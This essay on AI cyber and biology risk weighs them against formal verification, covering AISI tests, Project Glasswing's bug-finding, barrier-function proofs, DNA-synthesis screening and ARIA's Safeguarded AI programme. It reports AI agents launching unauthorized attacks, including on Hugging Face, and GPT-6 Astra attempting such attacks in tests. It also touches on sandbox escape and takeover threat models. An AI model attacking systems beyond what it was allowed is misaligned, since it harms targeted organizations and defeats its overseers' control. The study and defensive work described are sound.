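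AISI also tested for this behaviour itself, using only simulated targets and with the model's cyber safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Unlike the network ranges, which measure capability, this test measures what the model tends to do. The incidents mean defenders can't assume that an attacker needs a human motive.

Criminals are using AI too. In November, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) described the first case in which Google saw attackers use an AI tool to find and exploit flaws with no human involved. Google found the tool on a server that also held data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google didn't say how many organizations were affected or establish that the tool was responsible for the theft. The tool relied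 on flaws that developers had already fixed, so up-to-date software would have resisted it.

By the start of December, an AI-assisted attack had taken some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. As far as is publicly known, none of these attacks came close to California's threshold for a catastrophe.

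### Biology has labels but little measurement

People with PhDs or similar expertise scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and the leading models now score far higher. But AISI warns that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory.

Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping them make new ones. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Like OpenAI's cyber labels, this is a company's judgement of its own models, and it doesn't show how many more people could succeed with an AI's help than without it.

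A randomized trial is a much better way to find that out. In the one laboratory trial so far, 5.2% of the novices who had AI help completed the set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. With success this rare, the result depends on a handful of people. In two groups of 76, for example, these rates would mean four successes against five, which couldn't rule out that AI nearly doubles the success rate.

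The trial also used models from mid-2025. In cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve AISI's hardest range, but the next major version solved it every time. Laboratory skill may not improve that abruptly, since somebody still has to do the physical work, but the trial is weak evidence about models released more than a year later. It is evidence against a large effect at that time, and it can't confirm or refute Anthropic's later judgement.

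### Finding bugs came before proving their absence

When a model becomes good at finding software flaws, its developer can let defenders use it first. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations.

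The head start was probably short. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on various cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support the sceptics, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview a month earlier.

Even so, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious.

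Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft credits AI bug-hunting for the volume. The November roundup also mentions a new version of zlib with more than a dozen security fixes. An AI had proved a Lean rewrite of zlib correct nine months earlier, but users of the original library still depended on somebody finding its bugs one at a time.

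But by 22 May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that findings had reached 37,966 by November, and that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 217 of them, or 0.6%, as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

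That percentage makes the effort look worse than it was. It seems to cover only the open-source scan, which already had 23,019 findings in May, and not the flaws that companies found and fixed in their own products. The ledger is also incomplete. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that it listed 202 fixes when Anthropic's own dashboard showed 421, though even 421 is under 2% of the findings. Garrity, who works for the security vendor VulnCheck, also found that Claude rated 91.5% of a sample as high or critical severity, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Volunteers have to sort through the findings, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

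Companies that can change their own code do much better. Anthropic says its customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Bug-finding has a more basic limitation, which is that nobody knows how many flaws are left. One can make a rough estimate by letting two AIs search the same program independently. If each finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the second AI found half of what the first one found, so it probably found about half of everything. That puts the total at

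$$\frac{100 \times 100}{50} = 200.$$

Suppose two AIs each find 100 flaws in the same system, with 50 found by both. Together they have found 150 different flaws, and the overlap suggests a total of about 200, so about 50 remain. If both had found only 10 of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 1,000, with 810 still undiscovered. But similar AIs tend to notice and miss the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low. A proof of memory safety avoids this problem for the flaws it covers because it shows that none remain.

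Overlap is also a problem because an attacker could be the second person to find a bug. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a bug and a different researcher then found it independently. In response, they have published fixes more often instead of saving them up.

### The dates side by side

In this timeline, "test", "label" and "harm" describe the evidence of danger. Each verification result is marked as a capability, proof or deployment date.

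| Date | Danger | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats a model as "High" in cyber (label) | AI proves a Lean rewrite of zlib (capability date) |
| April 2026 | First model finishes AISI's 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts (test) | Project Glasswing starts (bug-finding) |
| May 2026 | Newer version finishes it in 6 of 10 (test) | Partners have found over 10,000 serious flaws (bug-finding) |
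| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face without permission (harm) | |
| August–November 2026 | | AI verifies curve25519-dalek and proves no-crash theorems for 123 libraries (capability date, and proof date for narrow properties) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's "Critical" in cyber; Anthropic's CB-1 in biology (labels) | |
| November 2026 | Google reports criminals exploiting flaws with no human involved (harm) | AI proves properties of Signal's encryption code (proof date) |
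| December 2026 | Two models have solved AISI's hardened range (test); attack on a UK government department (harm) | |
| Not yet | A catastrophe caused by an AI attack | AI-verified versions in use across most critical systems (deployment date) |

For cyber, the attack capability came first on the more relevant comparison. A model took over AISI's simulated network at least four months before AI verified libraries already in use. Counting the rewritten zlib would put verification first, because AI verified it two months before the takeover, but it was a new program that few people ran.

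The deployment dates are further apart. Attackers are already using AI against real organizations. For verification, the closest thing to a deployment date is Signal's, whose code was already in use when the proof appeared. That proof wouldn't have helped most of the victims. Google says attackers still mainly use stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and a correct encryption library doesn't stop someone logging in with a stolen password.

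AI can already do serious damage, and verification was not ready in time to prevent the first of that damage. It could still be ready before a catastrophic attack, and bug-finding improves the odds by removing some flaws in the meantime.

For biology, we have neither a date for measured dangerous capability nor a date for a protective proof. Nobody has measured how much 2026 models help a novice in the laboratory, so the date of Anthropic's CB-1 judgement marks when the company applied a label rather than when anyone demonstrated an effect. Nobody has proved anything that would protect people from a dangerous pathogen. A new laboratory trial with current models could supply only the first date.

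## Why guarantees come sooner for software than for biology and physical systems

AI has produced proofs about Signal's encryption code but none that would protect people from a pathogen. This gap exists mainly because people can model software better than they can model biology, so improving the provers wouldn't close most of it.

A programmer can look up most of what a proof has to assume about a processor, because engineers build processors to match a written description. If a chip adds two numbers wrongly, the manufacturer discards the chip and keeps the description. Biologists and hydrologists have to discover how cells and rivers behave, and their models could be wrong. If a cell does something that a model rules out, the biologist has to discard the model.

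### A proof about a water tank

Suppose a tank can hold 100 units of water, and at most 2 units flow in during each time step. A controller reads the level at the start of every step. If the level is 90 or more, the controller opens a drain that removes 3 units during the step. An engineer wants to prove that if the level starts at or below 92, it will be at or below 92 at the end of every step.

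Let x be the level at the start of a step and w the inflow during it. There are two cases:

- If x is below 90, the drain stays shut and the new level is x + w, which is less than 90 + 2 = 92.
- If x is between 90 and 92, the drain opens and the new level is x + w − 3, which is at most 92 + 2 − 3 = 91.

The new level is again at most 92, so the same argument applies to every later step, and the tank always has at least 8 units of unused capacity.

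Then a storm raises the inflow to 6. The level rises from 92 to 95, then 98, then 101, so the tank overflows on the third step. The proof is still valid, and a proof checker would still accept it, because it established only that the level stays at or below 92 if the inflow never exceeds 2.

The proof about the copy routine went wrong in a similar way when someone modelled n as a number that never wraps around. But a programmer can look up wrapping in the processor's manual, whereas there is no comparable reference for the most water a river will ever deliver.

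The engineer can weaken her assumption to allow any inflow up to 3 without changing the drain, which would still keep the level at or below 93. To allow for an inflow of 6, she needs a more expensive drain that removes 6 and keeps the level at or below 96. She could also measure the inflow and switch to a backup when it is too high, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. Even an inflow of 6 leaves the level below 99 after two steps, so a backup that shuts the inlet by then prevents the overflow. That backup wouldn't help with rain that falls straight into an open reservoir.

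The tank proof is an example of *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, write the central rule roughly like this:

$$\text{safe}(s) \;\text{and}\; \text{assumed}(i) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe}(\text{next state after } s \text{ and } i).$$

Here s is the water level and i is the inflow. They also show when components with such proofs can be connected without redoing the proofs. If the tank's proof assumes that inflow never exceeds 2 units, someone can justify that assumption by proving that the pump upstream never delivers more. The engineer can keep replacing assumptions with proofs about upstream components until she reaches something that nobody designed, such as the weather.

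### Barrier functions and learned certificates

The level 92 acts as a barrier that the water can't cross. For more complicated systems, engineers look for a *barrier function* B, which assigns a number to every possible state. As Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM2Cert*, it has to satisfy three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every state where the system might start.
- B is below 0 in every unsafe state.
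- The system can't move from a state where B is at least 0 to one where it is below 0.

For the tank, B(x) = 92 − x works. The engineer only has to check what can happen next from each safe state, not predict how the level will change over a year.

A barrier can also restrain an untrusted controller. *Control barrier functions*, discussed in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), are used to keep a controlled system inside a safe set. Suppose an AI controls the tank's inlet and the level is 91, so the drain is open. The next level will be 91 + w − 3, so a filter that allows at most 4 units of inflow keeps it at or below 92. If the AI requests 50 units, the filter lets in only 4. This works even if an attacker has taken over the AI, as long as the filter runs on a separate device that the attacker can't change.

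Finding a barrier function for a drone is much harder than finding one for a tank. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, hopes that AI can do the searching, because people can check a barrier function far more easily than they can find one. One method is to have a language model write a formula for the function. Another is to train a neural network to act as the function. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual way to do this, which is to train the network on a sample of states and then verify the conditions over all states.

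In one example from Cao and colleagues, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of a central point and must avoid a region at least 1.8 away. A language model proposed a controller and the barrier 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on a circle of radius 1. Automatic solvers quickly confirmed that the controller stayed within its limits and that the circle separated the starting states from the unsafe ones, but they timed out on the condition that the system always moves inward when it reaches the circle. An AI agent then proved that condition in Lean on its third attempt.

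The system verified certificates for 81 of 105 test problems in a run of two and a half hours. Older tools had certified 19 of the 51 problems they could handle, but only 11 of those certificates met the exact conditions Cao and colleagues required. Some tools had ignored a small area around the resting point, for example, or accepted approximate answers.

### How large a system can these proofs handle?

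Most standard test problems are small, which Cao and colleagues attribute to researchers choosing systems their solvers could manage. Researchers usually measure size by the number of *state variables*, the numbers that describe the system at a given moment. The tank has one, its water level. A drone has at least six, because its position and velocity each take three numbers.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the current limits. It trains *Lyapunov functions*, which are related to barriers but prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. Friction makes a ball in a bowl lose energy until it stops at the bottom, so its energy is a Lyapunov function.

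One method uses neural networks whose graphs consist of flat pieces, and checks each piece separately. A flat piece is lowest at one of its corners, so checking the corners is enough to show that the function is positive. In a small test, a network divided the plane into 16 regions and failed somewhere in 10 of them. The method turns each failure into a new training example and tries again.

With this method, it took 11 seconds to prove that a neural network could balance a pendulum, which has two state variables. The proof for a two-jointed robot arm, which has four, took 53 minutes and covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position.

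Other methods can handle somewhat larger machines:

- Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller for a ten-variable model of a drone and verified it over a limited region, with less than ten minutes of training.
- *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) puts limits on where a six-variable drone can go, but only for the next second.
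- For systems with random disturbances, *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports a limit of five variables.

These are different theorems, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they are all tiny compared with a national power grid.

Systems with more variables are harder to check. Harapanahalli and colleagues check 2ⁿ corners for n variables, which is 1,024 for their drone but more than a billion for a system with 30 variables. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that their checking problem is co-NP-complete, which most computer scientists think means that no method can solve it quickly in every case. The best hope for a grid is probably to divide it into small parts and connect their proofs, as with the pump and the tank. Capucci and Myers have worked out the algebra for this, but leave practical tools to future work.

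Even a proof about a drone is a proof about a mathematical model of the drone. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small neural network stands in for the drone's equations of motion, so a proof could be correct for the network but wrong for the drone. *Feedback Completion Certificates for Repeated Dwell Tasks with Time Windows* (2026) counts a drone's run as guaranteed only if its motion never differed from the prediction by more than the proof assumed, so nobody can be sure that a run qualifies until it is over.

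### The quality of the model matters more than its size

Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that an epidemic dies out in a model with ten connected populations. The proof took 77 seconds, far less than the robot arm took, and rival tools failed to finish within an hour. So AI can already prove theorems about epidemics, but the assumptions behind those theorems are a problem.

A version with a single population shows why. Let x be the fraction of people who are infected, β the rate at which they infect others, and δ the rate at which they recover. Then

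$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta x(1-x) - \delta x.$$

If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.25, the right-hand side is negative whenever anyone is infected, so the infection dies out. But if β is actually 0.5, the infection spreads until half the population has it, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the value of δ. As with the tank, the theorem is correct but the assumed value was wrong, and nobody knows a new pathogen's β in advance.

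Here are six kinds of system, ordered roughly from those that people can model best to those that they can model worst:

| System | Where the model comes from | A theorem one could prove | What could make the model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Written rules of the language and processor | No message makes the program write outside its buffer | A compiler bug |
| Chips | The manufacturer's design | The circuit carries out each instruction as described | Heat, wear or tampering |
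| Power grids and vehicles | Physics and measurements | A car at 20 metres per second stops within 68 metres if the grip is at least 0.3 | Ice |
| DNA synthesis machines | Software design and chemistry | The machine refuses every sequence on a list | Someone rewires the machine |
| Pathogens | Experiments on known strains | An outbreak dies out if β is less than δ | A strain that spreads faster |
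| Human behaviour | Observations of what people have done | No sequence of button presses overfills the tank | Someone opens a valve by hand |

Even chips can behave in ways people don't expect. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. But models of things people build can become very good. According to the same paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

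Human behaviour is at the bottom of the table, but proving a system safe doesn't always require predicting it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything people might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. If a tank's control panel has ten buttons, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 presses, and one proof can cover them all. This works because the harm would happen in the tank, so the method doesn't extend to cases where the harm depends on what someone believes after talking to an AI.

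Ammann suggests that verification in epidemiology and other complicated sciences may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check could catch a model that uses two different values of β for the same disease, but it couldn't show which value was right.

### DNA synthesis machines

A DNA synthesis machine makes strands of DNA from a sequence of letters. Tegmark and Omohundro want these machines not to operate "without a proof of safety". That could mean a proof about what the machine does with a sequence or, far harder, a proof about what the sequence does to people.

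The machine is partly an ordinary computer. Suppose experts compile a list of forbidden sequences, each 50 letters long. The specification could be:

$$\text{for all orders } s:\quad \text{machine makes } s \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no 50-letter stretch of } s \text{ is on the list}.$$

There are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible stretches, so nobody could test them all. The proof can cover them all without any biology, because it only has to show that the software checks every stretch correctly and that no order can reach the chemical pumps without passing the check. Engineers could also prove that nobody can change the list without the right cryptographic key. AI already proves theorems of this sort about encryption libraries.

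The proof wouldn't stop an owner from opening the case and connecting a laptop directly to the pumps. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's cryptographic keys. This would help if the machine couldn't run without the keys, but the guarantee would then also depend on the sensors working correctly.

Dickson, who doubts that proofs can cover the major AI threats, pointed out in 2024 that no synthesis machine came with a guarantee that it couldn't make smallpox. He argued that such a guarantee would be so valuable that examples would come to mind if it were remotely practical. This argument was fairly good when verifying ordinary software took years of expert labour, but it is much weaker now that an AI can verify an encryption library for $467.

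His argument is still strong against proofs about what a sequence does to people, because the human body is so hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both kinds of proof. They describe machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" as an easy early target, but they also imagine an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit. That AI would use a world model of how molecular structures cause disease, which nobody has. They concede in a footnote that even perfect physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

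Their more general reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This is plausible for some threats, but it doesn't help much with pathogens. A defender needs a model that gives the right answer for every sequence anyone might order, while an attacker needs only one sequence that works, and nature has already produced several.

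A better reply to Dickson is that the defender can use a cruder model and accept some false alarms. Omohundro suggests letting a machine make only what is on an approved list, but the machine would then refuse nearly all new research until a board had reviewed the work. Refusing only exact matches to known pathogens would let the machine make anything the experts missed. A compromise is to refuse anything that closely resembles a known pathogen and have a person review it.

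Suppose customers order a million harmless sequences a year and the machine wrongly stops 2% of them. Reviewers then have 20,000 sequences to examine. At half an hour each, this takes 10,000 hours, or about five people working full-time. That is little work for a whole industry, so a conservative check can be practical.

However, the check protects people only if every dangerous sequence resembles something on the list. An AI that could design a new kind of pathogen would break this assumption, just as the storm would break the assumption that "at most 2 units flow in". If Anthropic is right that its models can help people make known biological or chemical weapons but not new ones, a list of known pathogens targets the more immediate danger.

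A check at this *digital chokepoint*, the step where a sequence on a computer becomes a physical molecule, also has to be on nearly every synthesis machine. If 95% of the machines have a proved check, an attacker can look for one of the other 5%. By contrast, a water utility that installs a verified controller protects its own pumps even if no other utility installs one.

### Which catastrophes can proofs help prevent early?

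Proofs can help soonest against attacks that have to break into software. These include an AI escaping from a sandbox and attacks on power stations and water utilities, since the attacker has to get through computers before reaching the physical equipment. Formal models of those computers are already accurate enough to prove useful theorems about them.

Proved limits on individual machines could come nearly as soon as guarantees for software. A filter on a single tank or valve needs only a few variables, well within what current methods can handle, and it could prevent physical damage even after a break-in. Proving that a whole power grid stays stable under a neural controller is much further off. Ammann warns that a direct proof may not be tractable, so ARIA's programme starts with cybersecurity and leaves physical control until the tools improve.

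For known pathogens, AI could probably verify the screening software now if someone wrote the specification. Whether that prevented a catastrophe would depend on how good the pathogen list was and how many machines ran the software, and a prover can't improve either.

Proofs are unlikely to offer early protection against a new pathogen, because the missing knowledge has to come from experiments. They are even less suited to stopping an AI that causes a catastrophe by persuading people to do things. Guaranteeing safety against everything a person might do after reading a message would require blocking almost every message.

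## Research programme schedules against short AI timelines

The British funder ARIA launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. It planned to finish in late 2027 with an AI running something like an electricity grid under a mathematical guarantee. Within two years, ARIA had cancelled the part that was supposed to develop the AI and turned the programme's applications towards software, starting with cybersecurity. It made these changes mainly because AI was improving faster than the plan had assumed, and it kept the same end date.

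### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple's original thesis divided the work into three areas. One group would build tools, including a language for world models and a checker for proofs about them. A second would adapt leading AI models to write the world models, find the proofs and train controllers that people could verify. A third would apply the results to a valuable use, such as power grids, supply chains or clinical trials.

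ARIA funded the work in stages, starting with theory, for which it offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £5.4 million for a first round of applications, due in October 2024, and £8.4 million for a second round about a year later. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, software tools would get £14.2 million for projects of 27 to 30 months. A single non-profit organization would receive £18 million for the machine learning.

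In its June 2025 call for that organization, ARIA set out the remaining schedule:

- **Early 2026:** the machine-learning organization starts work.
- **July 2026:** ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four.
- **September 2026:** the theorists hand over a full specification of the new language.
- **August or September 2027:** the programmers finish the tools.
- **End of 2027:** the application teams deliver products or real pilots.

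The schedule was tight even if AI developed as expected. The application teams would have had the finished tools for only three to five months. They could have used prototypes before then, but a six-month delay at any earlier stage would probably have pushed the pilots past the end of the programme.

### Why the plan needed time and cooperation

The demonstration was meant to persuade AI developers worldwide to use superhuman AI only inside such safeguards until the most dangerous period was over. Dalrymple thought people expected this approach to take about 30 years of research, and that a successful programme could cut that to 10 years.

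An appendix to the thesis uses a simple game to show why the number of years matters. Two players each choose between the safe route and mainstream AI. The safe route takes 10 years, during which it earns 16.9% of what unrestricted AI would. Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of an accident that makes everything worthless, compared with 0.6% for the safe route. A player who takes the safe route alone has only a 5% chance of winning the race. These are one player's expected payoffs:

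| This player's choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player does better by choosing the safe route if the other player does too, but by racing if the other chooses mainstream AI. So an agreement could hold once both sides trusted it.

If the safe route takes 20 years instead of 10, the payoff when both players stay safe falls from 0.66 to about 0.46, while the payoff from cheating on a safe player falls only from 0.51 to about 0.50, so each player gains by cheating. The agreement also fails if people think mainstream AI is fairly safe. With a 10-year safe route but only a 10% chance of an accident, cheating on a safe player has a payoff of about 0.89, compared with 0.66 for staying safe.

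Dalrymple now thinks the agreement is out of reach. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview from mid-2026, he says that perceived risk has been falling since about 2024 and that China's effort to make its own advanced chips has ruined the case for everyone slowing down. He allows that a big warning could change this, though the attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been big enough so far.

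In the same interview, Dalrymple recalls estimating in 2022 that his approach would be ready in five to ten years, which would be between 2027 and 2032. One critic had expected it to take 30 to 60 years. Dalrymple now says that even his own range is too late for the original purpose of preventing anyone from deploying a dangerous superintelligence, because the method would need to be ready already.

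### Stopping the search for a machine-learning team

Applications for the £18 million award closed on 1 October 2025. By the end of November, ARIA had abandoned it.

Dalrymple told ARIA that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, because he expected many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop "to come online soon by default". He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop right away. The chief executive agreed.

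A plan like this goes out of date as AI improves. The programme runs for about 42 months, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, it would double six times during the programme, making the tasks 64 times longer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, AI Futures Project, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A doubling time of 4.2 months would give ten doublings, making the tasks 1,024 times longer. If that faster rate held, a planner who had assumed the slower one would underestimate task length at the end of the programme by a factor of 16.

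Dalrymple was clearly right that the abilities would arrive anyway for proofs about software. Within a year, Sun and colleagues had verified an encryption library with a general-purpose model. But the machine-learning team was also supposed to help experts build world models and to train controllers with verified backups. Progress on that work has been much slower, and a ten-variable drone is still near the limit for a verified neural controller. ARIA probably avoided paying for proof search that AI companies were about to provide, but it also gave up some work that nobody has done since.

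Cancelling the award also removed a risk. According to the original thesis, this work would "substantially facilitate AI misuse" if it succeeded, and it was to be kept secret. Tools for writing and checking specifications are much safer to publish.

### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann took over from Dalrymple as programme director and published a new thesis in May 2026 that moves the £18 million to tooling. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient to whatever AI arrives.

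ARIA changed the applications for a related reason. It had wanted to show that developers could offer powerful AI through a guaranteed system instead of a general-purpose chatbot. This plan assumed that developers might not make the most dangerous general models openly available. ARIA concluded that AI progress had proved this assumption wrong, and dropped the second round of funding for physical applications. First-round projects could still finish, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people about pharmaceutical supply chains.

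Cybersecurity comes first partly because it gives faster results. An engineer can attack a verified firewall the day it is finished, but might have to wait years for the storm that tests a power grid. (A firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure was Dalrymple's own leading idea for a demonstration.)

ARIA's current call asks teams to work in eight-week sprints, with a central group of attackers testing each verified system. ARIA was due to notify applicants on 30 November 2026, which leaves 13 months, or at most seven sprints, before the programme ends. A team that joins three months later would have time for five. That isn't long, but DeepMind needed only four weeks for its proofs about Signal, and a team working in sprints should have some results even if the last few sprints go badly.

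The more ambitious tools are further from being ready. One is Kolm, a database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them together. Dalrymple said in mid-2026 that these tools were on track to be useful by the end of 2027, but that nobody could try them yet.

### What Dalrymple said would not come in time

According to Mint, Dalrymple told the *Guardian* in January 2026 that people can't assume advanced AI systems are reliable, because the science needed for that is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure".

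But he was talking about the reliability of the AI systems themselves, and he added that people may still have time to control and mitigate the downsides. A verified firewall would help with that, since it doesn't depend on the attacking AI being reliable. His statement is therefore strong evidence against the original plan for advanced AI but rather weak evidence against verified infrastructure.

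He also predicted that AI could automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026, which looks about right if one allows for human help. In September, OpenAI said it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

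By mid-2026 Dalrymple put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, because he thinks recent models are becoming wise and good AIs will outnumber rogue ones. Under his revised plan, the good AIs would use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other and cooperate on defence. He says his evidence that the models are becoming wise is too personal to pass on, so it gives other people little reason to share his confidence.

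### Programme dates and forecasts on one line

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later median dates for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

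Here are those dates beside the verification programmes:

| Date | Verification programme | AI forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| About 2015 | DARPA has shown that verified software can resist attack | |
| March–September 2027 | | Amodei's window for a swarm that could take over the internet |
| End of 2027 | ARIA's programme ends | |
| March 2028 | | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
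| 2032 | Late end of Dalrymple's 2022 estimate | |
| 2047 | | Superforecasters' median for AGI |
| 2050 | | Experts' median for AGI |

ARIA's programme is due to end after Amodei's window closes, three months before OpenAI's target date and about two decades before the institute's medians. Dalrymple's original approach would finish after OpenAI's target date unless it took close to the minimum of five years, but even its latest finish date is 15 years before the superforecasters' median.

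ARIA's programme ends only three months before OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher, which leaves hardly any margin. The programme's end mostly marks when teams should be able to verify critical systems, though they may have verified a few by then. If operators then took two years to install what the teams had verified, deployment would finish at the end of 2029, 21 months after OpenAI's target. At the AI Futures Project's doubling time, the tasks AI can complete would also become about seven times longer during 2027.

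The slower panel's forecast doesn't imply that there is plenty of time, because an AI can learn to break into a water utility long before it outperforms most lawyers and accountants. Two models have already solved AISI's hardened network, and this result is compatible with AGI arriving in 2050. OpenAI's target matters mainly because an automated researcher could speed up both attacks and proofs, not because it is a date for catastrophe.

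DARPA's programme finished before every date forecast in the table, and its results held up, but a decade later ARIA is still trying to make the method fast and cheap enough for wide use. Finishing early didn't help much without a way to extend the method from the demonstration to other software.

### Does fast AI make the programmes obsolete?

Dalrymple expects the tools to become more valuable as the models that use them improve. One could draw nearly the opposite conclusion from ARIA's change of plan, that long research programmes make little sense when AI moves this quickly, because a model that anyone can rent may do a team's job by the time the team has been hired.

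Both are right about different parts of the programme. AI can substitute for a team that searches for proofs, but it makes more work for the people who have to read specifications, so a tool that helps them becomes more valuable. For example, the trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would take one person about 260 hours to read. A tool that doubles reading speed would save 130 hours a year if AI produces one proof of that size annually, and 6,500 hours if it produces 50.

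Kolm is a harder case because the teams that verified Signal's code, the 123 open-source libraries and curve25519-dalek all used existing proof tools, so AI agents may not need a new one. Ammann argues that those tools were designed for people and will work poorly on far larger proofs that many agents write in parallel. She could be right, but AI companies have the same problem and may solve it before the end of 2027. ARIA has partly protected itself against that by planning to let Kolm import proofs that Lean has checked.

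Faster AI progress can also make a tool more useful while leaving less time to use it. Suppose ARIA releases a tool at the end of 2027 and an AI capable of a catastrophic attack appears at the end of 2029, giving defenders 24 months to use the tool. If faster progress means the dangerous AI appears in the middle of 2028, they have six months, and the tool would have to be four times as useful per month to do as much good before then. ARIA can avoid some of this loss by releasing usable parts during 2027 instead of waiting until the whole tool is finished.

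## Who pays for AI verification, and whether the money changes the order

ARIA dropped its machine-learning award because it expected AI companies to develop the same abilities anyway. Other funders of verification have the same problem, because a grant can make protection arrive sooner only if it pays for something nobody else would have funded in time.

### Where the money comes from

Most of the publicly reported money is venture capital. Harmonic, which makes the Lean prover Aristotle, raised $75 million in September 2024, $100 million in July 2025 and $120 million that November, for a total of $295 million, according to SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025). The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that its rival Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, when Axiom was a year old and had about 20 employees.

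Both companies began with mathematics and are now moving into software. &Truth, which started in early 2026, has focused on software from the beginning. It raised $70 million from investors it didn't name, as Kim (2026) reports in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*.

Philanthropists have given much less. The trading firm XTX Markets is the founding donor of Renaissance Philanthropy's AI for Math Fund. The fund made 29 grants in its first round, and another round announced in March 2026 brought its total to $31.5 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. MIT News describes a grant to connect a large database of number theory to Lean's library, Mathlib.

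Lean depends on Lean FRO, which *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) describes as a nonprofit that no single company controls. In April 2026, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation announced Signal Shot. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) calls it a challenge to the community to formally verify Signal. The foundation's tool VeriLib lists every gap and axiom in a proof, with a reason for each (Tegmark, 2026). This list would make invented axioms, such as those from the early version of CryptoProver, much easier to spot.

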